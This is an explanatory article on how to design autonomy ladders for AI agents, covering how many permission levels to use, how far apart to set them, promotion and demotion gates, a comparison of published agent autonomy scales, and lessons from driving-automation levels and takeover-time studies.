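# How Many Levels of Autonomy an AI Agent Should Climb Through, and How Far Apart to Set Them

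## What an autonomy ladder is and what the number of levels decides

An autonomy ladder is an ordered series of permission levels that give an AI agent more independence as evidence of its reliability builds up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in an environment. Those actions range from harmless ones, such as searching a website, to consequential ones, such as moving money, so whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which a person must check. On a ladder, the agent starts under close checking, and people loosen the checks in stages as it builds a good record, or tighten them again if its record turns bad.

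A shop's refund agent shows how much depends on the number of stages. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and works out what to pay. On the lower rung of a two-rung ladder, an employee approves every refund before any money moves. On the upper rung the agent pays any refund that the policy permits, up to $1,000, and an employee audits the payments once a month. The shop could instead use six rungs, of which rungs 2 and 6 are the same as the two rungs of the short ladder:

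| Rung | What the agent may do | What people check | Most it could misspend before anyone looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recommend a refund | An employee decides and makes the payment | $0 |
| 2 | Prepare the payment | An employee approves each one | $0 |
| 3 | Pay up to $25 alone | Every payment, at the end of the day | $5,000 |
| 4 | Pay up to $100 alone | Every payment, at the end of the day | $20,000 |
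| 5 | Pay up to $100 alone | A sample, at the end of the week | $140,000 |
| 6 | Pay up to $1,000 alone | An audit, once a month | $6 million |

The figures are illustrative. The last column shows the worst case for 200 refunds a day, in which every payment is wrong and as large as the limit allows. On rung 3 that comes to 200 × $25, or $5,000, before the evening check. Refunds above a rung's limit still go to an employee for approval.

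A rung is one level of the ladder, defined by its scope and its oversight. Scope is the set of tasks, amounts, systems and conditions within which the agent may act. Oversight is what people do to check the agent, whether before it acts (as on rung 2), afterwards (rungs 3 to 6), or during the work, as when an employee watches a chat with a customer and can break in. Promotion moves the agent up a rung and demotion moves it down. Both apply to a stated kind of task, so the same agent can be on rung 5 for late parcels and rung 2 for damaged furniture. Between two rungs is a gate, which consists of a test the agent must pass and a person's decision to let it through.

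A detailed contract for each rung leaves less room for argument than a label such as "semi-autonomous". *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, defines each of four rungs as a contract that lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must supply, the gates, the rollout and audit duties, and the budgets or success criteria. On the lowest rung, the agent can search, retrieve and summarise, but it has no tool for proposing or executing a change.

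Step size is how much the possible harm, the oversight or the range of tasks changes between two adjacent rungs. On the two-rung ladder, the single step takes the worst case from nothing to $6 million. The six-rung ladder divides that increase into uneven steps. The worst case grows fourfold from rung 3 to rung 4 because the limit rises. It grows sevenfold from rung 4 to rung 5 because people check less often, while the limit stays the same. It grows about 43-fold from rung 5 to rung 6 because the shop both raises the limit and relaxes the checking. The number of levels determines only the average step size, so a six-rung ladder can still contain one very large step.

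### Capability, permission and the sales description

An autonomy ladder describes only what a system is allowed to do. "Level 4" on a numbered scale may also refer to what the system is able to do, or to the name a vendor sells it under, and the three often differ.

The clearest separation of the first two is in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes how ExxonMobil rates its agents on two five-level scales, one for what an agent can technically do and one for how much autonomy it may exercise. Managers choose a permission level no higher than the capability level, based on how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated four for capability because it can plan and finish an open-ended job, but the company runs it at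 permission level three, under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems depend on. Another system, which helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, is rated three for capability and two for permission. It may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well.

Both systems sit one level below their ceiling, but Zheng and colleagues add that this is not a rule and that an agent may run at its ceiling where people understand the risks and manage them well. In practice, this lets a company change an agent's permissions without reassessing its capability. The company could limit the data-repair agent to recommendations, build better ways to roll back mistakes, promote it to supervised action, and demote it if conditions changed, while its capability rating stayed at four.

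An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a strong agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that a weak agent can run unsupervised if its work is simple and well-bounded. Their example of a weak agent is one with access only to a calculator, which does sums in the background all day.

Published scales often mix what a system can do with how closely it is supervised. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. One scale in the compendium begins with a system that can conduct "a single automated task" and ends with one that performs all tasks "without oversight or control". The first phrase is about ability, but the second is partly about supervision. A higher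 level on such a scale could therefore mean that the system has become better or that its owner has stopped watching it.

An agent's permission can also change when the agent itself has not. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that its owner tested and approved under certain assumptions about how volatile the market is and how easily the agent can buy and sell. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions. The model, strategy and login credentials are unchanged, but the evidence behind the permission no longer applies, so the owner has reason to cut the trading limits or go back to approving each order. The same could happen to the refund agent in the week after a product recall.

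The sales description is the least informative of the three. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, reports for the marketing trade that vendors disagree even on whether a person signs off on an agent's work. The software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition, while Amazon's guide leaves it out. A business that buys "an agent" therefore still has to find out what the product can do and decide which rung to start on.

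### What a ladder needs beyond a scale

A scale that only describes systems needs only categories clear enough that two people looking at the same system give it the same number. The best-known example is the six levels of driving automation. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary from the engineering body that maintains the levels, describes them as "descriptive rather than normative" and states that they imply no particular order of market introduction. The levels also do not depend on how people behave. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, because the level records the role that the design assigns.

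A ladder needs a rule for moving between levels as well as a set of categories, because an agent moves along it according to performance. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) mainly criticises existing taxonomies for describing levels without specifying what evidence justifies an increase in autonomy, who must authorise it and how to tell when it should end. The paper's own rule applies to each skill separately. It divides the agent's outputs into blocks of equal length and computes each block's correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To move up, the agent needs a correction rate that is lower than it was three blocks earlier and also below a fixed ceiling. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must also record an authorisation, because the agent cannot promote itself.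 The system demotes the skill automatically when the correction rate crosses a threshold or when the inputs look too different from familiar ones.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a weakness in the rule, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend planted checks to find out which. Their pilot study, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, measured output quality and its recovery after a change of topic. It did not move an agent up the tiers, so the promotion rule is still untested.

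*Soei* (2026) similarly describes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each level above the lowest requires its own evidence. An agent holds a level for one class of task and loses it automatically if a measure crosses its threshold in repeated tests or live results, for example after an upgrade of the underlying model.

### Where numbered scales come from

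The practice of numbering levels of automation goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* examined how an operator at the surface should share control of a remote underwater vehicle with a computer, and it set out ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers the full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts by itself and always tells the human. At level 8 it tells the human only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

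That scale measures oversight and leaves out scope. Rung 2 of the refund ladder corresponds to level 5. Rungs 3 to 6 all fall within levels 7 and 8, although the worst case on rung 6 is 1,200 times the worst case on rung 3.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out) and lets each have its own level of automation. A single level for the whole agent would hide differences between these functions. The refund agent on rung 2, for example, already looks up orders and calculates amounts without help, so its automation is high for the first two functions, but an employee still controls the payment.

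Shajari puts the same difficulty in mathematical form for permissions. A set of permissions A is contained in another set B if A is no more permissive than B in any respect, so B allows every request that A allows. Containment is only a partial order, meaning that for some pairs neither set contains the other. For example, if one agent may pay up to $300 with daily checks and another may pay up to $100 with weekly checks, each is freer than the other in one respect. The second ranks higher by worst-case total ($140,000 against $60,000), but a manager who mainly fears a single large fraud would rank the first higher. Anyone who builds a ladder has to choose one sequence of permission sets and defend its order.

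### Few rungs or many

With two rungs, each promotion is a large risk, because the shop must go from approving everything to auditing once a month, and its only evidence is the drafts that employees have approved. Those drafts show how well the agent applies the policy, but little about what happens once customers discover that no person reads their claims. Demotion is hard too, because the shop must return to full approval and lose all the labour savings, so a manager may well put it off.

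With more rungs, each promotion risks less, but the climb takes longer. If each gate takes four weeks to collect and review results, a six-rung ladder, with five gates, takes 20 weeks to climb, and an eleven-rung ladder, with ten, takes 40. A new model, prompt or tool introduced during the climb can weaken the evidence behind earlier promotions. If the supplier replaced the model every six months and each replacement sent the agent back to the bottom, the agent would never reach the top of the eleven-rung ladder.

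Levels can also be so close together that the difference between them has no practical effect. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt a five-level autonomy scale and map it to three risk tiers, with levels 1 and 2 in the lowest tier and levels 3 and 4 in the middle one. The tier determines which controls they recommend, so moving from level 1 to level 2 does not by itself change the controls. Zheng and colleagues kept their permission scale to five levels partly because lawyers and risk officers have to use it as well as engineers. They say that five levels have worked in their company, but that others may want more or fewer. Their evidence is experience from that one company, and they leave to future work how much the assignment of levels varies from case to case.

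A gate adds about the same amount of time wherever it is placed, but its benefit depends on the size of the step it divides. In the refund ladder, an extra rung at $50 between rungs 3 and 4 would add four weeks and split a fourfold step into two twofold steps. An extra rung between rungs 5 and 6, with the $1,000 limit and the weekly sample, would also add four weeks, but it would split the 43-fold step into a tenfold step and a roughly fourfold step.

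## Choosing what changes from one level to the next: the scales proposed for AI agents

The designer of a ladder has to decide what should change between levels before deciding how many levels to have. The shop's refund ladder raised the payment limit at one step and relaxed the checking at another, but it could also have added new kinds of complaint or allowed only payments that the shop could recover. Most published scales for AI agents have five or six levels, but they measure different things, so the same agent can move up on one scale while staying at the same level on another.

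### What each scale varies

Feng and colleagues vary the role of the user. In their example, the agent's model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, as does the request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, does part of the work and can take over the rest at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on plans and findings but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

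Levels 3 and 4 differ only slightly. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the final report should look like before writing it, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. To make the levels easier to check, Feng and colleagues list the controls that a developer must build for each one, such as a way for the user and agent to hand work back and forth at level 2 and approval requests for consequential actions at level 4.

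In the ExxonMobil framework by Zheng and colleagues, which pairs a permission scale with a capability scale, several things change at once from one permission level to the next. The nicknames for the five permission levels describe how much attention people give: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. At level A3 ("eyes on") the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the damage. At A4 people set the goal and limits in advance and handle exceptions but no longer watch each step, and some actions may be irreversible. An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so an agent at C3 can go no higher than A3. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company must redesign the application before using it.

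*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Its autonomy scale, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, describes the AI's role, which rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. The vocabulary overlaps with Feng and colleagues' and is easy to confuse. The "consultant" at level 2 here is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word at their level 3 for a person whom the AI calls on.

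*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels of driving automation into a scale of agent autonomy. The levels differ in how much of the work a system does alone and when a person must step in. The paper adds separate scales for goal complexity, generality and efficacy, so each agent gets a profile of four ratings. Efficacy measures how much an agent can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are.

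*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) also adapts the driving levels into a scale for company computer systems. The scale is part of AAM/5C, a design in which software agents detect and repair faults. It replaces the road conditions in which a self-driving car may operate with the range of situations that a company policy covers, and the safe stop with a return to the last stable state. The lower levels differ in who decides and who acts, while level 4 differs from level 3 in how critical the actions are that the system may take alone.

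| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | What mainly changes | Stated reason for the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 operator, 2 collaborator, 3 consultant, 4 approver, 5 observer | The user's role | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A1 does a small task when called, A2 advises, A3 acts under supervision, A4 pursues a goal within limits, A5 runs operations within policies | Supervision, scope and reversibility together | Five levels separate meaningful differences and stay usable in reviews. Other organisations may need another number |
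| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C1 gives results when called, C2 helps people decide, C3 completes defined tasks, C4 plans from a goal, C5 runs whole operations | Technical ability | The same. Others could merge C1 and C2, or add levels for learning |
| *Levels of AGI* | 1 tool, 2 consultant, 3 collaborator, 4 expert, 5 agent | The AI's role | None in the summary by *Defining AI Agents* |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0 none, A.1 restricted, A.2 partial, A.3 intermediate, A.4 high, A.5 full | How much the system does alone | None beyond the adaptation of the six driving levels |
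| Goujon | 0 passive, 1 assisted, 2 supervised, 3 conditional, 4 governed autonomous | Who decides, then how critical the actions are | None beyond earlier work on self-managing software |

Only Zheng and colleagues argue for the number of levels they chose. They wanted reviewers from different teams to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, and they expected people to apply a complicated scale inconsistently or ignore it. They do not report trying four levels or six. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) divides the levels differently, based partly on how little of the program's code the developers wrote themselves, and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on the specifics of each level.

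### Whether anyone has tested the levels

None of these five proposals tests its number of levels or measures how often two people assign the same level to the same agent. Goujon's book is conceptual and reports no empirical results.

Feng and colleagues outline a test for finding an agent's level, though they have not run it. Testers would have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help and check whether its success rate reached a chosen threshold. If the agent fell short, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. This fits poorly with their view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent with a better model would need less help and be assigned a higher level, even if its developer had not changed the user's role.

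Studies have measured how well raters agree on similar scales, with different results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) had two of its authors independently rate 20 people's work sessions on a five-level scale of how much each person delegated to AI. They chose the same level for only half the sessions, but never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had 52 AI experts rate what level of human involvement was feasible for a range of work tasks, with at least two experts rating each task. Their agreement was 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is also perfect agreement.

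Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, obtained much closer agreement. They asked 448 Microsoft developers what they did and did not want AI to do, and sorted 1,535 answers into five levels according to who decides and who acts. They followed written rules that listed phrases typical of each level, such as a demand for approval or a right to veto. They checked each answer against the levels in order, from the least autonomy to the most, and chose the first that matched. When two researchers independently re-coded the answers of 67 developers, their weighted kappa was 0.94. About 8% of all answers still fell between two levels.

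The written rules probably explain part of the improvement, but the tasks also differed, and spotting a demand for approval in a short answer is easier than judging a whole work session. The method could be applied to an autonomy scale by writing down the question that separates each pair of neighbouring levels, asking the questions in a fixed order, and choosing the lower level when the answer is unclear. A one-level disagreement may do little harm in a survey, but on the ExxonMobil scale, a disagreement between A3 and A4 would be about whether anyone supervises the agent's work.

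### One coding agent on five scales

One example shows how much the choice of scale matters. A developer gives a coding agent a task in an internal reporting tool's code. The agent edits files freely and opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared code. It merges the changes itself if the automated tests pass, and asks the developer for help if it can't get them to pass. The developer follows the agent's log and can undo any merge, and a colleague releases the merged code to users once a week.

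On Feng and colleagues' scale, this agent is at level 4 because it contacts the developer only when it is stuck. This assumes the developer has chosen to let it merge code without approval, which level 4 permits because the user can set the conditions for approval. Feng and colleagues also place two real coding agents, SWE-agent and Devin, at level 4, and GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3.

Zheng and colleagues list advanced coding agents under capability level C4. The example fits their permission level A3, because they count a change saved to a code repository as reversible and the developer still supervises. It fits A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, where a system works alone in certain circumstances (here, when the tests pass) and a person takes charge in others. It also fits Goujon's level 3, where a system takes actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous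 supervision and refers anything else to people.

*Levels of AGI* is harder to apply. The agent drives the work once it has the task, which suggests level 4, "expert". But it starts only when the developer gives it a task, and level 2 covers an AI that "takes on a substantive role, but only when invoked by a human". Two careful raters could therefore differ by two levels. The table below uses level 4.

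The differences are easier to see when one fact about the agent changes at a time, so each of the last three columns changes only the fact in its heading.

| Scale | As described | Merged code goes live at once and can permanently delete customer data | The agent may also change payment code | The agent cannot ask for help, and people have only an off switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
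| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4 | A3 | A5, which is above its C4 ceiling |
| *Levels of AGI* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.4 | A.4 | A.4 | A.5 |
| Goujon | 3 | Needs a person's approval | 4 | No level fits |

Only the loss of contact with people changes the rating on every scale. With immediate release, a bad merge that a colleague might have caught before the weekly release could permanently destroy data, yet three of the five ratings stay the same. Access to payment code changes only Goujon's rating. If a company used Feng and colleagues' levels as its whole ladder, the agent could gain both powers without passing a gate, because neither would count as a promotion.

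Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal. The protection would come from the conditions attached to the level rather than from the level itself.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale also reflects the immediate release that their autonomy scale does not capture. It combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment, which is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. When a colleague releases the code, the environment is mediated, and substantial, lasting changes there give a rating of E.3 out of 5. If the code goes live without a person in between, the closest category is the physical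 environment, which raises the rating to E.4. That category fits imperfectly because software that acts directly on live digital systems does not handle tangible objects, so a company that adopted this scale for coding agents would have to add a category for live digital systems.

Goujon's answers are the strictest. He requires a person to validate any irreversible action, however minor. Even at level 4, which allows highly critical actions, software must check each one against a signed company policy before the agent carries it out. His top level relaxes human supervision but keeps extensive automatic control, whereas the top levels of the other scales mostly describe the absence of people.

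### What gets lost when everything shares one number

The step from A3 to A4 at ExxonMobil combines three changes. People stop supervising individual steps, actions may become irreversible, and the scope grows from one workflow to a whole system. Suppose the coding agent moves up to A4 and a month later deletes customer records. The remedy might be to bring back supervision, restore the weekly release or narrow the code the agent can touch, and knowing the agent's level does not help in choosing among them. A demotion to A3 would reverse all three changes when reversing one might have been enough.

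A single sequence also leaves out useful combinations. If oversight, scope and reversibility each had three settings, there would be 27 combinations, and a five-level scale could include at most five of them. One of the others might suit the agent best. For example, a company might let the agent change any part of the code without approval, as long as every change waited a week before release.

A single level can be wrong for an agent part of the time, because the level depends on what the agent is doing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), which also adapts the driving levels, uses a guide dog as an example. When the dog refuses to step out in front of a car, Mirsky puts its disobedience at level 2. When it pulls its handler around an obstacle, and so briefly takes control of the route, she puts it at level 3.

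Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the number of systems it can reach and the sensitivity of its data, then use the scores to assign it a single risk tier. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. In their illustration, a decision-support tool that only gives advice is in the highest tier because it handles regulated data.

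That rule is reasonable for deciding which agents deserve close attention, but it works poorly as a set of levels for an agent to climb. The decision-support tool is already in the top tier, so it would stay there even if its owner let it act on its own advice. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the top tier and none are in the lowest. A company that used the method would need to keep the twelve scores visible and tie each permission to the scores relevant to it.

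More dimensions also create more opportunities for error, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. For what an agent may do, their scoring guide assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions and a 1 to agents that can only read or advise. In the example, however, the agents that execute purchases and payments receive a 1. A score of 3 would have moved them from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may reach different results.

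Raters may still answer narrower questions more consistently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, two raters agreed on the overall level of delegation in half the sessions, but reached 91.2% agreement on how people had handled four phases of the work: planning, implementing, reviewing and the outcome. The comparison is loose because the phases had their own categories instead of the five delegation levels. It does suggest that some of the disagreement arises when a rater has to combine several observations into one verdict.

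### When to use one ladder, a grid or several ladders

A single ladder is the easiest to explain, and it works well if only one thing needs to change or if the company always changes several things together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that researchers should describe progress with one framework instead of several overlapping ones, and adopts six levels of human intervention in science. The levels also differ in scope, from a single data analysis at level 1 to the choice of scientific problems at level 5, but a rough common scale is still useful for comparing systems across a field. Permissions have to be more exact because software and staff must act on them.

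A grid suits an agent when two things about it can change independently and a failure in each would call for a different response. For the coding agent, one side of the grid could show who checks a merge and the other how soon the code goes live. A promotion would then move the agent one square in one direction, and after a problem with releases, it would lose only its release permission. The drawback is that two scales of five levels make 25 squares, and someone has to decide which ones the agent may enter. In practice, a company would probably forbid most of them and define a few.

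Separate ladders are better when one agent does several kinds of work with different costs of failure. The coding agent might have the following permissions on the same day:

| Kind of change | Check on each merge | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Automated tests, and a weekly sample | At once |
| Reporting tool | Automated tests, and a daily look at the log | Weekly, by a colleague |
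| Payment code | A developer approves it beforehand | Weekly, by a colleague |

The answers Choudhuri and colleagues collected also support separate ladders. For coding, testing and running infrastructure, the median developer accepted AI that produces work but needs a person's approval before the work takes effect. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the median developer accepted only AI that makes suggestions. Developers' reasons also changed from one step to the next. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, while those who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to make their own approval optional. These are the preferences of employees at one company and do not show what is safe, but they suggest that staff who are comfortable with one increase in an agent's autonomy may resist the next for an unrelated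 reason.

Separate ladders slow promotion because each one needs its own evidence. Suppose the coding agent completes 300 tasks a month: 200 on documentation, 80 on the reporting tool and 20 on payment code. If every gate required a record of 200 tasks, the agent could reach its first gate after one month for documentation, two and a half months for the reporting tool and ten months for payment code. Merging the ladders would shorten the wait, but most of the evidence for a promotion on payment code would then come from documentation. It makes more sense to combine kinds of work that use the same tools and fail in similar ways, and to leave payment code under approval while its own record is short.

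## Placing boundaries where the human's job changes: lessons from driving automation

Once a company knows what its ladder should vary, it has to decide where each rung ends. Carmakers have argued about such boundaries for more than a decade, mostly in terms of the six levels of driving automation in J3016, a voluntary SAE International document first issued in 2014 (the April 2021 edition is apparently the latest). No car moves up these levels by driving well, so they don't form an autonomy ladder. California's permits, which separate testing with a driver from testing without one, come closer. But the most important boundaries between the SAE levels fall where the job of the person in the car changes, and researchers have measured how well people cope with some of those changes.

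### Four questions, six levels, three jobs

SAE International classifies a driving feature by who controls steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to events, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and whether the feature works only under certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
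| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driver's job changes much more at some steps than at others, although the steps look even in the table. Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) takes over the pedals and a Level 2 system also steers, but the driver has to watch the road as closely as before. At Level 3 the driver may look away and becomes what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user", who needn't supervise the car but must respond to its requests to intervene and notice obvious faults such as a broken suspension. At Level 4 the same person is a passenger and may sleep, because the car can bring itself to a safe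 stop if nobody responds. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive, but the person is still a passenger.

The person therefore has only three jobs across the six levels: driver at Levels 0 to 2, fallback-ready user at Level 3 and passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The job changes only at Level 3, where the person no longer has to watch the driving, and at Level 4, where the person is no longer the fallback.

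A level also indicates little about how difficult the driving is. SAE International notes that driverless shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE treats the division of roles and the driving conditions as independent, but combines them in one set of numbers "for simplicity". A proper description of a driving feature has to give both its level and its conditions, just as a proper description of an agent has to give both its level and its scope.

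Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. This convention works for classifying designs, but it would be dangerous on an autonomy ladder, which has to go by what people do. If the employee on rung 2 of the refund ladder approves every payment without reading it, the shop has no check on those payments, even if its rules require one.

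### The takeover problem at Level 3

Level 3 depends on a person who is free to watch a film but can be driving again within seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets a timed procedure for this handover. The car issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take back control, and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the limit after later amendments.

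Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how fast people take over, which researchers have mostly studied in driving simulators. A participant typically reads or watches a video while the simulated car drives itself. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time the participant's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

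The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took over more slowly when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds in studies that compared a large time budget with a small one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so a long takeover time is not always a bad sign.

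Takeover time also depended on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. This is a problem for Level 3, because a car that rarely needs help gives its driver little practice. Similarly, an employee who hears from an AI agent twice a year will probably respond more like a first-time participant.

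All these figures are averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that collisions happen among those slow outliers. They also stress that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and looked at the time budget as well, meaning the time between the warning and the point where the system reaches its limit. They count a takeover from the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Five of the experiments they compare show the pattern:

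| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times | Budget recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

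Across ten experiments, Liang and colleagues found that drivers took over the controls after an average of 2.65 seconds, while the recommended time budgets allowed an average of 6 seconds more. Researchers recommended the extra time because a driver who has started to steer may not yet understand the traffic. Their recommendations depend partly on which budgets each team tested. In four of the five rows above, the recommended budget starts at the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have done better.

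Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more time than they need improves results up to a point, but that too much extra time makes results worse, partly because drivers may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm. They recommend predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer, instead of using a fixed time budget.

The same calculation applies to an agent that relies on a person to step in when it fails. Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and pages an engineer when a repair goes wrong. The typical engineer logs in after 6 minutes, but one in twenty takes 25, and each then needs 10 minutes to work out what the agent has done. If customers start losing data 20 minutes after the page, the typical engineer is ready to act with 4 minutes to spare and the slow one is 15 minutes late. The company could page people earlier or make the agent's log easier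 to read. It could also give the agent a safe way to freeze the system, which would help even if nobody answered.

Handovers are easier for the refund agent. If it passes an unusual claim to an employee who has gone to lunch, the claim waits and no money is paid out. A level that relies on handovers is much safer when doing nothing is an acceptable outcome.

### Where people lose the ability to step in

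People also struggle to take over from machines in work other than driving. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in an exchange about levels of automation, combined 18 experiments on tasks such as process control, air traffic control and flying drones. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, which the researchers ranked from least to most automated to check whether performance rose or fell with the ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

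More automation went with better performance while everything worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). With more automation, people also tended to be less aware of what was going on (−0.29). The experiments showed no level of automation below which the benefits came without these drawbacks, so they don't support the simple advice to choose a medium level.

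The damage seemed greatest at the boundary between systems that only gather and analyse information and systems that also recommend or choose an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is probably because people who choose each action themselves keep track of the situation, while people who receive a recommendation don't have to.

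The −0.90 deserves caution because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the researchers looked for the boundary after they had seen the data. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that anyone can use experimental results to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that simpler ones do not. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from that.

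If the boundary is real, the refund ladder starts on the wrong side of it. The agent already recommends a refund on rung 1, so an employee could get used to agreeing before the agent can issue one. The shop could add a lower rung on which the agent finds the order, the delivery record and the relevant policy, and the employee works out the refund. This wouldn't reduce the worst-case loss, which is already zero, but it would keep employees in practice for when they have to handle refunds without the agent. It would also produce human decisions to compare with the agent's.

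### A missing level and a misleading order

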